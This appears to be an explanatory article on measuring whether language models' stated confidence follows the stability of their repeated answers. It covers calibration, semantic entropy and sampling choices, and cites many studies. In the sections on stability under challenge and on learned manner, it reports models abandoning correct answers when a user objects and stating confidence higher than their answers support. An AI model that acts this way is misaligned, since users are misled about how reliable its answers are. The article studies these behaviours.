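# Does a language model's verbal confidence follow the stability of its answers, and how can the link be tested?

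## Verbal confidence, answer stability and correctness

There are two ways to gauge a language model's confidence in an answer. Verbal confidence is the certainty expressed in the model's reply when it is asked how sure it is, either as a number ("90% sure") or a phrase ("I think so, but I may be mistaken"). Answer stability is how often the model gives the same answer when asked the same question several times, each time in a new conversation. High verbal confidence may or may not accompany high stability, and neither guarantees that the answer is right.

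Much of the later work builds on two papers. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to state a confidence such as "61%" or "medium" with its arithmetic answers. Its confidence stayed moderately accurate on kinds of problems it had not been trained on. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters to predict which questions they would answer correctly. This ability carried over only partly to new tasks.

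### Why the same question gets different answers

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A sampling routine draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. These two steps repeat until the answer is complete.

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Turkey and gives 60% probability to the token that begins "Ankara" and 40% to the token that begins "Istanbul". Ten separate runs will produce about six answers of Ankara and four of Istanbul. The model is the same in every run, but the sampled token can differ, and the rest of the answer builds on it. A long calculation contains hundreds of sampled tokens, any of which can change the steps that follow.

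Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the token probabilities before the sampling routine draws a token. At temperature T, the routine raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 1, nothing changes. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40, T = 0.5 turns these into 0.36 and 0.16, which rescale to about 0.69 and 0.31. At T = 2, the probabilities become about 0.55 and 0.45. As T approaches zero, the probability of the leading token approaches one, so "temperature 0" means in practice that the routine always picks the most probable token.

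A stability figure therefore means little unless the temperature is reported with it. Ten runs at temperature 0 would all give Ankara because of the setting, hiding the model's 60–40 split between answers. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, chose temperature 0 to get consistent outputs. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, collected a DeepSeek model's stated confidence at temperature 0 but sampled its repeated answers at 0.8 so that any variation would show.

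Token probabilities can be read without repeated runs, but Lin and colleagues point out that they apply to particular wordings. "Ankara", "It's Ankara" and "The capital is Ankara" make the same claim, yet the claim's probability is split among them, and a complicated claim has more paraphrases than anyone could list. Measures of stability avoid this problem by comparing the meanings of the sampled answers.

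Training affects both a model's answers and the way it talks about them. After its first training, on a huge body of text, a model only continues text, and may follow a question with another question. Instruction tuning then trains it on requests paired with good replies, so that it answers. Developers often add training on human feedback. As the philosophical essay *The Polite Liar* (2025) describes, people pick the better of two replies, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and further training makes the language model more likely to produce replies with a high predicted reward. This can make answers less varied as well as change their tone. Kadavath and colleagues found that their feedback-trained models appeared badly calibrated, but that a simple temperature adjustment corrected most of the miscalibration.

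### Three relations, and four questions that pull them apart

Verbal confidence, answer stability and correctness can pair off in three ways.

Faithfulness is agreement between verbal confidence and stability. In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) score how decisive an assertion sounds from 0 to 1, then use resampling to score the model's underlying confidence on the same scale. Faithfulness is 1 minus the absolute difference between the two scores, or 1 minus the average difference if a reply contains several assertions. Both needless hedging and missing hedging lower the faithfulness score, but whether the answer is correct doesn't affect it.

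Calibration is agreement between confidence and the rate of correct answers. If a model is calibrated, 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. The remaining relation, between stability and correctness, has no short name, but people rely on it when they trust an answer because a model keeps repeating it.

A hypothetical model answers four questions about capital cities ten times each. For any given question, it states the same confidence all ten times. The correct answers are Ottawa, Canberra, Astana and Dodoma.

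| Capital of | Ten answers | Stated confidence | Stability | Share correct | Faithful? | Calibrated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Ottawa 10 | 95% | 100% | 100% | yes | yes |
| Australia | Sydney 10 | 95% | 100% | 0% | yes | no |
| Kazakhstan | Astana 5, Almaty 5 | 90% | 50% | 50% | no | no |
| Tanzania | Dodoma 5, Dar es Salaam 5 | 55% | 50% | 50% | yes | yes |

"Yes" here allows a difference of five points. On Australia, the model is wrong and would give the same wrong answer if asked again, so 95% describes its own state fairly but is a very poor guide to whether the answer is correct. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, call such errors "honest mistakes", which only more knowledge can fix. In a small trivia test, Meyer and colleagues found real examples, in which every extra sample repeated the wrong answer. Kazakhstan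 is the case that better self-report could fix, since the model's answers vary and its stated confidence doesn't reflect that. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) describes real instruction-tuned models with a similar mismatch, which stated high confidence while their token probabilities were spread across the options.

The Tanzania example gets a "yes" for calibration partly by luck. If the model's answers had been split between Dar es Salaam and Arusha, which are both wrong, its stated confidence of 55% would have been just as faithful to the stability of its answers, but 55 points above its accuracy of zero.

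Calibration is a property of a group of answers, and the table treats the ten answers to each question as a group. Researchers usually group answers by stated confidence instead. That would put the Canada and Australia answers in one group at 95% confidence, with ten of the twenty right, and the average would hide the good calibration on Canada.

None of the three relations implies another. In the Australia example, confidence is faithful to stability, but neither of the other relations holds. In the Kazakhstan example, stability and correctness are both 50%, but the stated confidence is 90%. For calibration alone, suppose a model gives perfectly stable answers to ten questions, gets six right and states 60% confidence every time. Its confidence equals its success rate but is 40 points below its stability on every question.

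If a model's stated confidence always equals the stability of its answers, and answers with stability p are right a fraction p of the time, then answers stated with confidence p are also right a fraction p of the time, which means the confidence is calibrated. But calibrated confidence isn't necessarily faithful to stability, even when stability matches correctness. Suppose a model's answers have 100% stability on half the questions and are always right, and have 20% stability on the other half and are right 20% of the time. If the model states 60% confidence on every question, its confidence is calibrated, because 60% of its answers are right overall, but it differs from the stability by 40 points on every question.

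### Correlation, ECE and AUROC

Correlation measures how far two quantities rise and fall together, from −1 (exactly opposed) through 0 (no linear or rank trend) to 1 (in perfect step). Pearson's version measures how closely the pairs of values fit a straight line. Spearman's replaces the values with their ranks, so only their order matters. Over the four questions, stated confidence (95, 95, 90, 55) and stability (100, 100, 50, 50) have a Pearson correlation of 0.67 and a Spearman correlation of 0.94. Spearman's is higher because the order is nearly right and ranks don't reflect the size of the 40-point excess on Kazakhstan. Confidence and the share correct (100, 0, 50, 50) have a correlation of 0 on either version. Stated confidence can therefore follow stability quite well without following correctness at all. A high correlation also doesn't mean the stated numbers are right, since a model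 that always stated half its stability would have a correlation of 1.

Expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes calibration in one number. Answers are sorted into bins by stated confidence, and each bin's gap is the absolute difference between its average confidence and the share of its answers that are correct. The ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. In the example, the 95% bin holds twenty answers, half of them correct, so its gap is 45 points. The 90% bin holds ten answers and has a gap of 40 points, and the 55% bin holds ten and has a gap of 5. The ECE is 0.5 × 45 + 0.25 × 40 + 0.25 × 5, about 34 points, or 0.34. The result depends on how the bins are chosen, and Kadavath and colleagues use ten with equal numbers of answers in each.

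The calibration gap is mean confidence minus the share of correct answers. Here it is about 34 points, the same as the ECE, because the model is overconfident in every bin. The two measures differ when a model is overconfident in some bins and underconfident in others. For example, if a model gets six of ten answers right at a stated confidence of 90%, and eight of ten right at a stated 50%, its mean confidence and its accuracy are both 70%. The calibration gap is then zero, while the ECE is 30 points.

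AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination, or how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Suppose three right answers have confidences of 90%, 80% and 60%, and two wrong ones have 70% and 50%. The right answer has the higher confidence in five of the six possible right-wrong pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random confidences give 0.5 on average. The forty answers about capitals also give 0.5, because the right and wrong answers have the same mix of confidences, with ten at 95%, five at 90% and five at 55% in each group.

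A model can do well on ECE and badly on AUROC, or the reverse. Yona and colleagues describe a model that is right 60% of the time and attaches 0.6 to every answer. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A model that stated 99% on every right answer and 98% on every wrong one would have a perfect AUROC but, if it were often wrong, a high ECE. Neither measure takes stability into account when computed on stated confidence, so good scores on both still leave faithfulness untested.

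### What could produce a link

Suppose that over some thousands of questions a model's verbal confidence does rise and fall with its stability. At least three explanations would fit.

A model's stated confidence may depend on a signal in its internal activations that tracks how divided its answers are. Philosophers call this sort of self-knowledge privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates it with hunger, which a person can notice without watching their own behaviour, while everyone else has to watch it. According to *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), a model with such access should report on its own state better than another model that sees the same text. A correct report is not enough to show privileged access, because a model can, for instance, name the temperature at which it wrote a sentence by judging how wild the sentence looks. *Agentic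 Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the evidence for privileged access in general as mixed.

Another possibility is that the model judges how hard a question is in general, as any observer could. If a model gives divided answers to obscure questions and also states lower confidence whenever a question looks obscure, its confidence and stability will correlate across a mixed set of questions, even if its confidence doesn't depend on which obscure questions it can answer. Kadavath and colleagues raised this worry in a footnote, where they allow that their model could be learning "how hard is this question in general?" *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (Bao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) defines difficulty as the share of a reference group of models that get the problem wrong, whereas confidence belongs to one model and its answer.

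It is hard to tell whether a model's confidence reflects its own state or a question's general difficulty, because models tend to get the same questions right and wrong. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, compared three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2) and found that pairs of them were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions. With so much overlap, signals inside one model can predict which questions another will get right, without any access to the other's state. The most informative questions are therefore those that some models get right and others get wrong. If most models fail a question but the tested model gives the same answer every time, it should express high confidence if it reads its own state and low confidence if it judges general difficulty.

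Stated confidence may instead be a learned manner of speaking. Training text is full of phrases like "certainly" and "I believe", and a model can learn where they usually appear without using any information about its own answers. Lin and colleagues noted that even good calibration could arise this way, if a model imitated a well-calibrated person. Feedback training may also bias stated confidence, since *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) reports that reward models give higher scores to replies that state high confidence. Xia and colleagues looked for the source of stated confidence in the training data. For the open model OLMo2-13B, examples that merely resembled expressions of confidence had more influence than examples about the subject of the question, which is consistent with imitation. The opposite was true of the two 7-billion-parameter OLMo models, so the 13B result may not generalise.

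These explanations can combine. A model might base its confidence on its internal state but, from a habit of sounding assured, compress its ratings into the range from 80% to 100%, which would leave a high correlation and a poor ECE. A habit of phrasing can also look like a judgment of difficulty. Yona and colleagues warn of a model that learns to hedge whenever a question contains a rare name. Its hedges would fall mostly on questions where its answers really are unstable, so a plain correlation would make it look self-aware.

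What "I'm fairly sure" tells a user depends on what produces the phrase. If it reflects the model's internal state, the model would probably give the same answer again. If it reflects the question's general difficulty, it doesn't warn the user when this particular model is unreliable on an easy question. If it is only a learned manner of speaking, it may tell the user nothing. Answers without a hedge can also mislead, because, as *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) notes, people take the absence of a hedge as a sign of certainty. The source of the phrase also matters to developers, who increasingly build systems in which a model must choose between answering from memory and running a search. A separate, cheaper model could judge general difficulty. A learned manner would be a bad basis for the choice, because retraining the model to sound more assured could make it search less without adding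 to its knowledge.

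## How answer stability is measured

To test whether verbal confidence follows answer stability, researchers must measure both. How they measure stability depends on what counts as agreement. Two answers may count as agreeing if they have the same wording, don't contradict each other, or mean the same thing. Each definition has its own measure, and the results can differ a lot for the same set of answers.

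### Three measures for ten answers

Suppose a user asks a model when Barack Obama was born, and the model answers "1961". In ten fresh samples, the model then answers "1961" seven times, "1962" twice and "August 1961" once.

The simplest measure is exact-match agreement, the share of the k samples that are identical to the original answer A:

agreement(A) = (number of samples identical to A) / k

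In this example, agreement is 7/10, or 0.7. "August 1961" counts as a disagreement, although it is compatible with "1961". To reduce false disagreements, researchers usually have a program extract the final answer and standardise its format. For example, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) treat 26 and 26.00 as the same number in *When Models Hesitate*. This works well for numbers and option letters, but badly for sentences, because the same answer can be worded in many ways.

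Yona and colleagues count only the samples that contradict the original answer:

conf(A) = 1 − (number of samples that contradict A) / k

Only the two "1962" samples contradict "1961", so conf(A) is 0.8. Yona and colleagues chose this rule because models often add detail. For example, "Honolulu, Hawaii" and "Hawaii" are compatible answers to where Obama was born, and a stricter rule would make a model that alternates between them look unsure. But the rule also counts vague samples as support. If all ten samples had been "in the twentieth century", conf("1961") would be 1, even though none of them gave the year.

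Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers spread over different meanings. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, set out the steps. Researchers sample the answers and group them into clusters with the same meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, which means that if either is true, the other must be true as well. "August 1961" entails "1961", but "1961" doesn't entail "August 1961", so they go into separate clusters. The entropy is

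SE = −Σ p(s) ln p(s)

where p(s) is the share of samples in cluster s and the sum runs over all the clusters. With shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the terms are 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23, which add up to 0.80. The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning, and ln 10, or about 2.30, if they had ten different meanings. If researchers have access to the model's token probabilities, they can use those in place of the counts. In that version, p(s) is the total probability of the sampled replies in a cluster, divided by the total for all the sampled replies.

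The same ten samples give other results if the model's original answer was different:

| Original answer | Exact match | conf(A) | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1961" | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| "August 1961" | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| "1962" | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.80 |

Exact match and conf(A) describe a particular answer, as verbal confidence usually does, while semantic entropy describes the whole question. If a model answers "1962" with 20% confidence and about 20% of its samples agree, its stated confidence matches its samples, but entropy alone can't show that. Entropy can also exceed 1, so researchers can correlate it with stated confidence but can't subtract one from the other.

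All three measures work best when a question has a single right answer. A model that can name many prime numbers will give varied answers when asked for one, so its answers will look unstable even though the variation doesn't reflect uncertainty. Yona and colleagues left out ambiguous questions for this reason.

### Choices that change the result

Measuring stability requires deciding which answers agree. If the judge in the example were more lenient and put "August 1961" in the same cluster as "1961", the semantic entropy would fall from 0.80 to 0.50. Yona and colleagues used a language model, Gemini Ultra, to detect contradictions. On 100 examples, its confidence scores correlated at 0.97 with scores based on labels the researchers wrote. Simple matching rules can misjudge answers. Meyer and colleagues found that theirs marked "Hazell" as wrong because the reference answer was "James Hazell",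 and they used the same rule to decide whether samples agreed. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found a model that seemed to give 20 different answers on a test with four options. The number fell to four once Althoubi excluded replies that matched none of the options.

Temperature can matter even more. Suppose a single token decides between the three answers about Obama, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The expected agreement with "1961" is 0.70 at temperature 1, 0.81 at temperature 0.7 and 0.91 at temperature 0.5. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, sampled at 0.5, Arana and colleagues at 0.7, and McCabe and colleagues at 1, so their stability figures aren't directly comparable. Some companies don't let users set the temperature, so Meyer and colleagues had to sample Claude Sonnet 5 at its provider's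 default.

The original answer may be a random sample or the "greedy" answer, which the model gives at temperature 0. The greedy answer isn't always the most common one. Suppose a model begins its reply with "Istanbul" 40% of the time, and writes "It's Ankara" and "The capital is Ankara" 30% of the time each. The greedy answer is Istanbul, the most likely opening, although 60% of samples say Ankara. If the original is a random sample, it will sometimes be an uncommon answer, which lowers the average agreement. In the Obama example, the expected exact-match agreement would be 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1², or 0.54.

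Another measure is the share of samples that give the most common answer, which *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) uses. This share tends to overstate stability when there are few samples. If a model is evenly split between two answers, whichever answer appears more often in ten samples will make up 62% of them on average, because chance puts one answer ahead about three times in four.

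### How many samples are enough

An agreement score based on few samples is a rough estimate. If the true agreement is p and the model is sampled k times, the score's standard error, or the typical size of its sampling error, is √(p(1 − p)/k). With p = 0.7 and k = 10, that is √0.021, or about 0.14. Between five and nine of the ten samples will match about 92% of the time, so two questions with equally stable answers could score 0.5 and 0.9. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 takes 84 samples.

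Few studies draw as many as 100 samples per question. *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) does so with open models.

| Samples | Used by | Standard error at true agreement 0.7 | Chance that all match at 0.7 | Chance that all match at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Meyer and colleagues | 0.26 | 34% | 73% |
| 5 | Arana and colleagues | 0.20 | 17% | 59% |
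| 10 | McCabe and colleagues | 0.14 | 3% | 35% |
| 20 | Yona and colleagues | 0.10 | under 0.1% | 12% |
| 50 | Ding | 0.06 | under 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 100 | Pal and colleagues | 0.05 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

Unanimous samples don't prove that a model's answers are perfectly stable. As the last two columns show, a model that would give a different answer 30% of the time still often gives three matching samples. This sampling noise also makes any correlation between stability and verbal confidence look weaker than it is, unless the analysis corrects for it.

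Semantic entropy estimated from a small sample is also too low on average, because rare meanings often don't turn up. McCabe and colleagues borrowed a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they haven't seen. The estimated share of meanings that the samples cover is 1 − f/k, where f is the number of meanings seen exactly once in k samples. In the Obama example, only "August 1961" appears once, so the estimated coverage is 0.9, and dividing the three observed meanings by 0.9 gives an estimated total of about 3.3. McCabe and colleagues used a refined version of this estimate to adjust entropies from ten samples, for five models of 3.8 to 12 billion parameters. The adjusted values were closer to a 100-sample benchmark for every model on all four sets of questions.

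### Resampling, rewording and challenge

So far, stability has meant that a model gives the same answer when the same prompt is repeated. A model can be stable in that sense and still change its answer when a user words the question differently or objects to the first reply.

Ding's data give some idea of stability under rewording. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computer science course wrote their own prompts for the same pool of questions and drew 50 samples for each. Ding counted GPT-4.1 as "confidently wrong" on a question when at least 80% of the samples agreed but no more than 30% were correct. This happened on 28% of the questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions, no matter whose prompt the model received. An average of only 2.5 participants tested each question in each condition, so this is a fairly weak test of rewording. When the options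 were shuffled, the accuracy of the majority answer fell from 50% to 29%, according to Althoubi's summary of Ding's results. This suggests that some of the agreement depended on the options' position rather than their content.

Meyer and colleagues kept each question and answer fixed and used different but equivalent wordings to ask for the probability that the answer was right. The stated probability moved by 4 to 8 points on average, and for 4% to 9% of answers it crossed a threshold of 80%. A study therefore can't infer how stable a model's stated confidence is from how stable its answers are.

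To measure stability under challenge, Pal and colleagues let a model answer, objected with a phrase such as "Your answer to the initial question is incorrect", and recorded whether the model kept its answer. If confidence guides these decisions, a model should keep high-confidence answers more often than low-confidence ones. To test this, they sorted each model's answers into ten bands of confidence and calculated the Spearman correlation between confidence and the share of answers kept. The correlation is 1 if the share kept rose with every step up in confidence, and near zero if the model kept low-confidence answers about as readily as high-confidence ones.

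When confidence was measured by resampling, Llama 3.1 8B averaged a score of 0.59 across four sets of questions, Gemma 2 9B averaged 0.57 and Mistral Small averaged 0.68. On GPQA, however, Llama scored 0.02 and Gemma 0.12, so stability barely affected which answers they defended. For the closed models, Pal and colleagues measured confidence from token probabilities instead of resampling. GPT-4o averaged 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro only 0.44. Results for a single set of questions are uncertain, because with ten bands even a correlation of 0.6 could arise by chance.

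Whether a model keeps an answer also depends on the objection. Mistral kept 73% of its correct answers when asked if it was sure, but 43% when told it was wrong. An objection is a kind of new evidence, and a model trained to be agreeable may give up an answer it would repeat in every fresh sample.

Pal and colleagues also tested how models update their estimates. They gave each model some of a patient's measurements, asked for the probability of diabetes, then revealed the remaining measurements and asked again. Bayes' theorem gives the correct second estimate, based on the first estimate and the probabilities the model assigned to the new measurements with and without diabetes. Llama's second estimate typically missed this value by about 24 points, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by about 50. For every model except GPT-4o, the second estimate predicted the diagnosis less well than the first.

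### What "internal" confidence can mean

Resampling measures what a model tends to answer under a given prompt and temperature. Researchers often describe the stability of these answers as the model's internal or intrinsic confidence, although resampling doesn't examine the model's internals. It also usually covers only the final answer, so it can miss unstable reasoning steps that lead to a stable conclusion.

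Token probabilities are a more direct measure. A researcher can take the probability of the words in the answer, or ask the model whether its answer is true and compare the probabilities of "T" and "F", as Pal and colleagues did. Researchers can also train a probe to read a confidence score from the model's hidden states, which are its activations as it processes text.

These proxies can lead to opposite conclusions about whether a model defends its confident answers. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Llama kept its answers more often when resampling showed them to be stable, with a correlation of 0.64. But when Pal and colleagues used token probabilities to measure confidence in the same answers, the correlation was −0.89, meaning Llama kept its answers less often when its measured confidence was higher.

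Each of these measures is a proxy for the model's uncertainty, which may not be a single quantity. The probability of an answer's words depends on the choice of phrasing as well as on uncertainty about the facts. The results of resampling depend on temperature. A probe learns whatever predicts its training labels, so if those labels record which answers were right, it predicts correctness rather than measuring uncertainty. When a study reports that a model's words are faithful to its internal confidence, the claim applies only to the proxy the study used.

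### Unstable answers and stable mistakes

Unstable answers are a useful warning of errors. Arana and colleagues gave 130 prompts to GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, making 520 pairs of prompt and model. The prompts were school mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions and instructions such as writing a sentence without digits. Each model answered each prompt five times. When all five answers agreed, the answer was wrong in 40 of 421 cases (9.5%). When the five answers didn't all agree, the majority answer was wrong in 61 of 99 cases (62%).

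The warning still missed 40 of the 101 errors. Its AUROC was 0.96 for the instructions but only 0.68 for mathematics and 0.66 for multiple choice. Arana and colleagues found that their measure, the entropy of the extracted answers, did about as well as semantic entropy. But they scored every answer as a number, a letter, or a pass or fail, and the two measures are practically the same for such answers, so the result doesn't show that researchers can ignore meaning in longer answers.

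The 40 missed errors were stable mistakes, which resampling can't detect. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) presents the method as a way to find confabulations, which are wrong answers that are also arbitrary. Confabulations are only some of the false statements models make.

Tan and colleagues counted an error as stable if the greedy answer was wrong and 15 further samples all had the same meaning. In Qwen 2.5 and Llama models of 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer unstable errors but about as many stable ones, or slightly more. Semantic entropy was no better than chance, or barely better, at telling stable errors from right answers (AUROC 0.36 to 0.54). That is almost inevitable, because stable errors are defined by their lack of variation in meaning. A more informative result is that probes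 of the models' hidden states also did worse on stable errors (AUROC 0.75 to 0.86) than on unstable ones (0.86 to 0.96) when trained and tested on the same set of questions.

Tan and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which may have inflated the number of stable errors. If a single token decides the answer, as in the Obama example, an answer with 70% probability at temperature 1 would appear in all 15 samples 0.5% of the time at that temperature and 23% of the time at 0.5.

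Stable mistakes can be common on hard questions. Ding found that when at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed on a GPQA question, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. The course participants hadn't recorded which version of the model they used, but when Ding repeated the comparison with a fixed version on 48 questions, agreement still averaged 89% and accuracy was only 48%. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) reports similar results for the GPT-4.1 family, with high-agreement answers right between 42% and 83% of the time.

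Reasoning seems to make wrong answers more alike. Althoubi tested two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, whose reasoning mode can be switched on or off without changing the model. For each question, Althoubi calculated the chance that two wrong answers picked at random would match. If a model gives one wrong answer three times and another twice, four of the ten possible pairs match, so the chance is 0.4. Turning reasoning on raised the average chance of a match in all ten comparisons, for instance, from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model on a set of mathematics problems. Reasoning also made errors rarer, but those that remained were harder to detect by resampling.

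With strong models on easier tests, there may be almost no variation to study. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 each gave the same answer all five times on 97.4% of the 77 questions in a law school admission test. The leading models' few errors were the same in all five samples.

Verbal confidence can sometimes catch errors that agreement misses. Meyer and colleagues tested DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on 100 trivia questions from TriviaQA, and dropped one whose answer was disputed. For DeepSeek, verbal confidence had an AUROC of 0.956, compared with 0.765 for agreement with three extra samples. For Sonnet, the figures were 0.937 and 0.790. All three extra samples repeated the mistake in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight.

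These counts are very small, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide: 14% to 79% for four out of nine (44%), and 3% to 65% for two out of eight (25%). Using only three samples also puts agreement at a disadvantage, because the score can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Four of DeepSeek's nine errors had full agreement, so its AUROC for agreement couldn't have been higher than 0.78, even if every right answer had also had full agreement. More samples might have broken some of those ties.

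In Ding's comparison on 50 GPQA questions, by contrast, GPT-4.1 mini's correctness correlated more strongly with agreement (0.31) than with stated confidence (0.21), though the intervals were wide and overlapped. The stated-confidence figure covers only 39 questions, because the program that read the replies couldn't find a usable confidence score for the other 11.

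## How verbal confidence is measured

Testing whether verbal confidence follows stability also requires a way to measure verbal confidence. A researcher can ask the model to rate its confidence with a number or a label, read the hedges in an ordinary reply, or let the model choose whether to answer. A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

### Numbers, labels, hedges and passes

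The simplest method is to ask for a number along with the answer. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, told models to answer trivia questions and then "state your confidence as a percentage from 0 to 100". The model writes the number after its answer, so it can take the answer into account. But it also reads the request for a confidence rating before answering, which may change the answer.

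Researchers can ask for confidence in a separate call, after the answer is fixed, so that the request cannot affect the answer. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) does this with a second prompt that asks for only an integer from 0 to 100, where 0 means almost no chance of being right. Researchers can also swap in a different answer and see whether the number changes. However, the model is then rating text that it reads, and it might rate another model's answer in the same way.

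Ordered labels replace the number with a scale of words. Cacioli also tried ten labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", but with this prompt the accuracy of five of the seven models fell from 59–76% to between 0.2% and 4.2%. This may be because the prompt asked for a rating of "the answer above" before the model had answered. Llama 3.1 8B still got 65% right, but only 31% of its replies were readable. This is a failure of one prompt, so it is weak evidence about labels in general.

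Spontaneous hedges are closest to what users normally see because they appear without being requested. Early chat models produced very few. *Relying on the Unreliable* tested nine GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude models in 2023, and only about 5% of their replies to a plain multiple-choice prompt contained any expression of certainty or doubt. When prompted for such expressions, the models expressed certainty more often than doubt, and 47% of the answers they presented as certain were wrong.

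Hedges are more common in a recent test, although the questions differ too. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedges predicted errors only slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.56), because three quarters of the errors had no hedge. The models also hedged only slightly more often when a question left out what it referred to and they had to guess what the user meant. They hedged 27% of their wrong answers to these questions, compared with 22% for complete questions.

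In the last format, the model chooses whether to answer or pass under a scoring rule. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses c points and a pass scores zero. If the model's confidence in its answer is p, its expected score for answering is p − c(1 − p), which is above zero only if p is above c/(1 + c). With c = 1 the threshold is 50%, and with c = 4 it is 80%. If the model answers under the first rule and passes under the second, its choices imply a confidence between 50% and 80%.

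*Relying on the Unreliable* used the c = 1 version with people, who had to decide whether to rely on an AI's answer about a capital city or look it up themselves. When applied to a model, the rule penalises misplaced confidence, whereas a phrase like "I'm fairly sure" carries no penalty. But each choice shows only whether the model's confidence is above or below a threshold. Inferring confidence from these choices also assumes that the model is trying to maximise its score, and a model trained to be helpful may answer whatever the penalty.

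### Why a hedge and a number can disagree

In "I think it's Ankara", the hedge comes before the answer. Unless the model has already reasoned its way to Ankara, it generates the hedge before the answer is in the text, while a number at the end can depend on the answer. The two are also used differently in the training data, where hedges are part of a polite tone and percentages tend to be round numbers. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that either kind of statement may reflect a learned communication style instead of what the model knows.

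Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, compared hedges with stated confidence numbers in the same models on SimpleQA. When the prompt told Claude Sonnet 4 to hedge if uncertain, its hedges separated right answers from wrong ones well (AUROC 0.82), but its numbers were no better than chance (0.49). GPT-5 showed the opposite pattern, with 0.53 for hedges and 0.72 for numbers. Without the instruction to hedge, the hedges were worse in both models (0.62 for Claude and 0.50 for GPT-5). Some of Claude's advantage with hedges may come from refusals, which Tao and colleagues counted as zero confidence. Still, a poor result in one format doesn't show that a model would do badly in the other.

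### Turning hedges into scores

To compare a hedge with a stability score, researchers first have to turn the hedge into a number. Some earlier work only recorded whether a hedge was present, which puts "I'm almost sure" and "I have no idea" in the same category. Yona and colleagues define decisiveness as the probability a reader would assign to the statement being true, based only on the reply's wording. They again used Gemini Ultra as the judge, with several scored examples in the prompt.

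To check the judge, Yona and colleagues rewrote each of 100 model answers to include a phrase such as "highly likely", then averaged the judge's scores for each phrase. These averages generally agreed with the probabilities that people had assigned to the same phrases in a survey. Yona and colleagues give no correlation for this comparison, although they give one for their stability score.

The survey covered only 18 phrases, so Tao and colleagues built a larger test. Four models wrote 40,000 answers at five levels of certainty, and online workers rated a sample of 10,000, with five ratings for each. Tao and colleagues discarded about three quarters of the ratings, keeping only those close to the average that their most careful workers gave for each level. This left 1,622 sentences with at least three ratings. The prompt from Yona and colleagues, run on GPT-5, had a root-mean-square error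 of about 17 points out of 100 against the average human ratings. A simpler prompt on the same model had an error of about 14 points, and a small model that Tao and colleagues trained for the task had an error of 7 points.

The small model had an advantage because it learned from other ratings in the same survey, but a version trained without human ratings still had an error of only 9 points. The filtering also makes people appear to agree more than they do. Tao and colleagues say that "I believe the answer is apple" could reasonably mean 30% or 70%. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) instead gives each phrase a range of values by fitting a probability distribution to many ratings of the same hedge. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) ties its scale to more human data, using a meta-analysis of how people read 35 expressions, from "impossible"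 to "definite".

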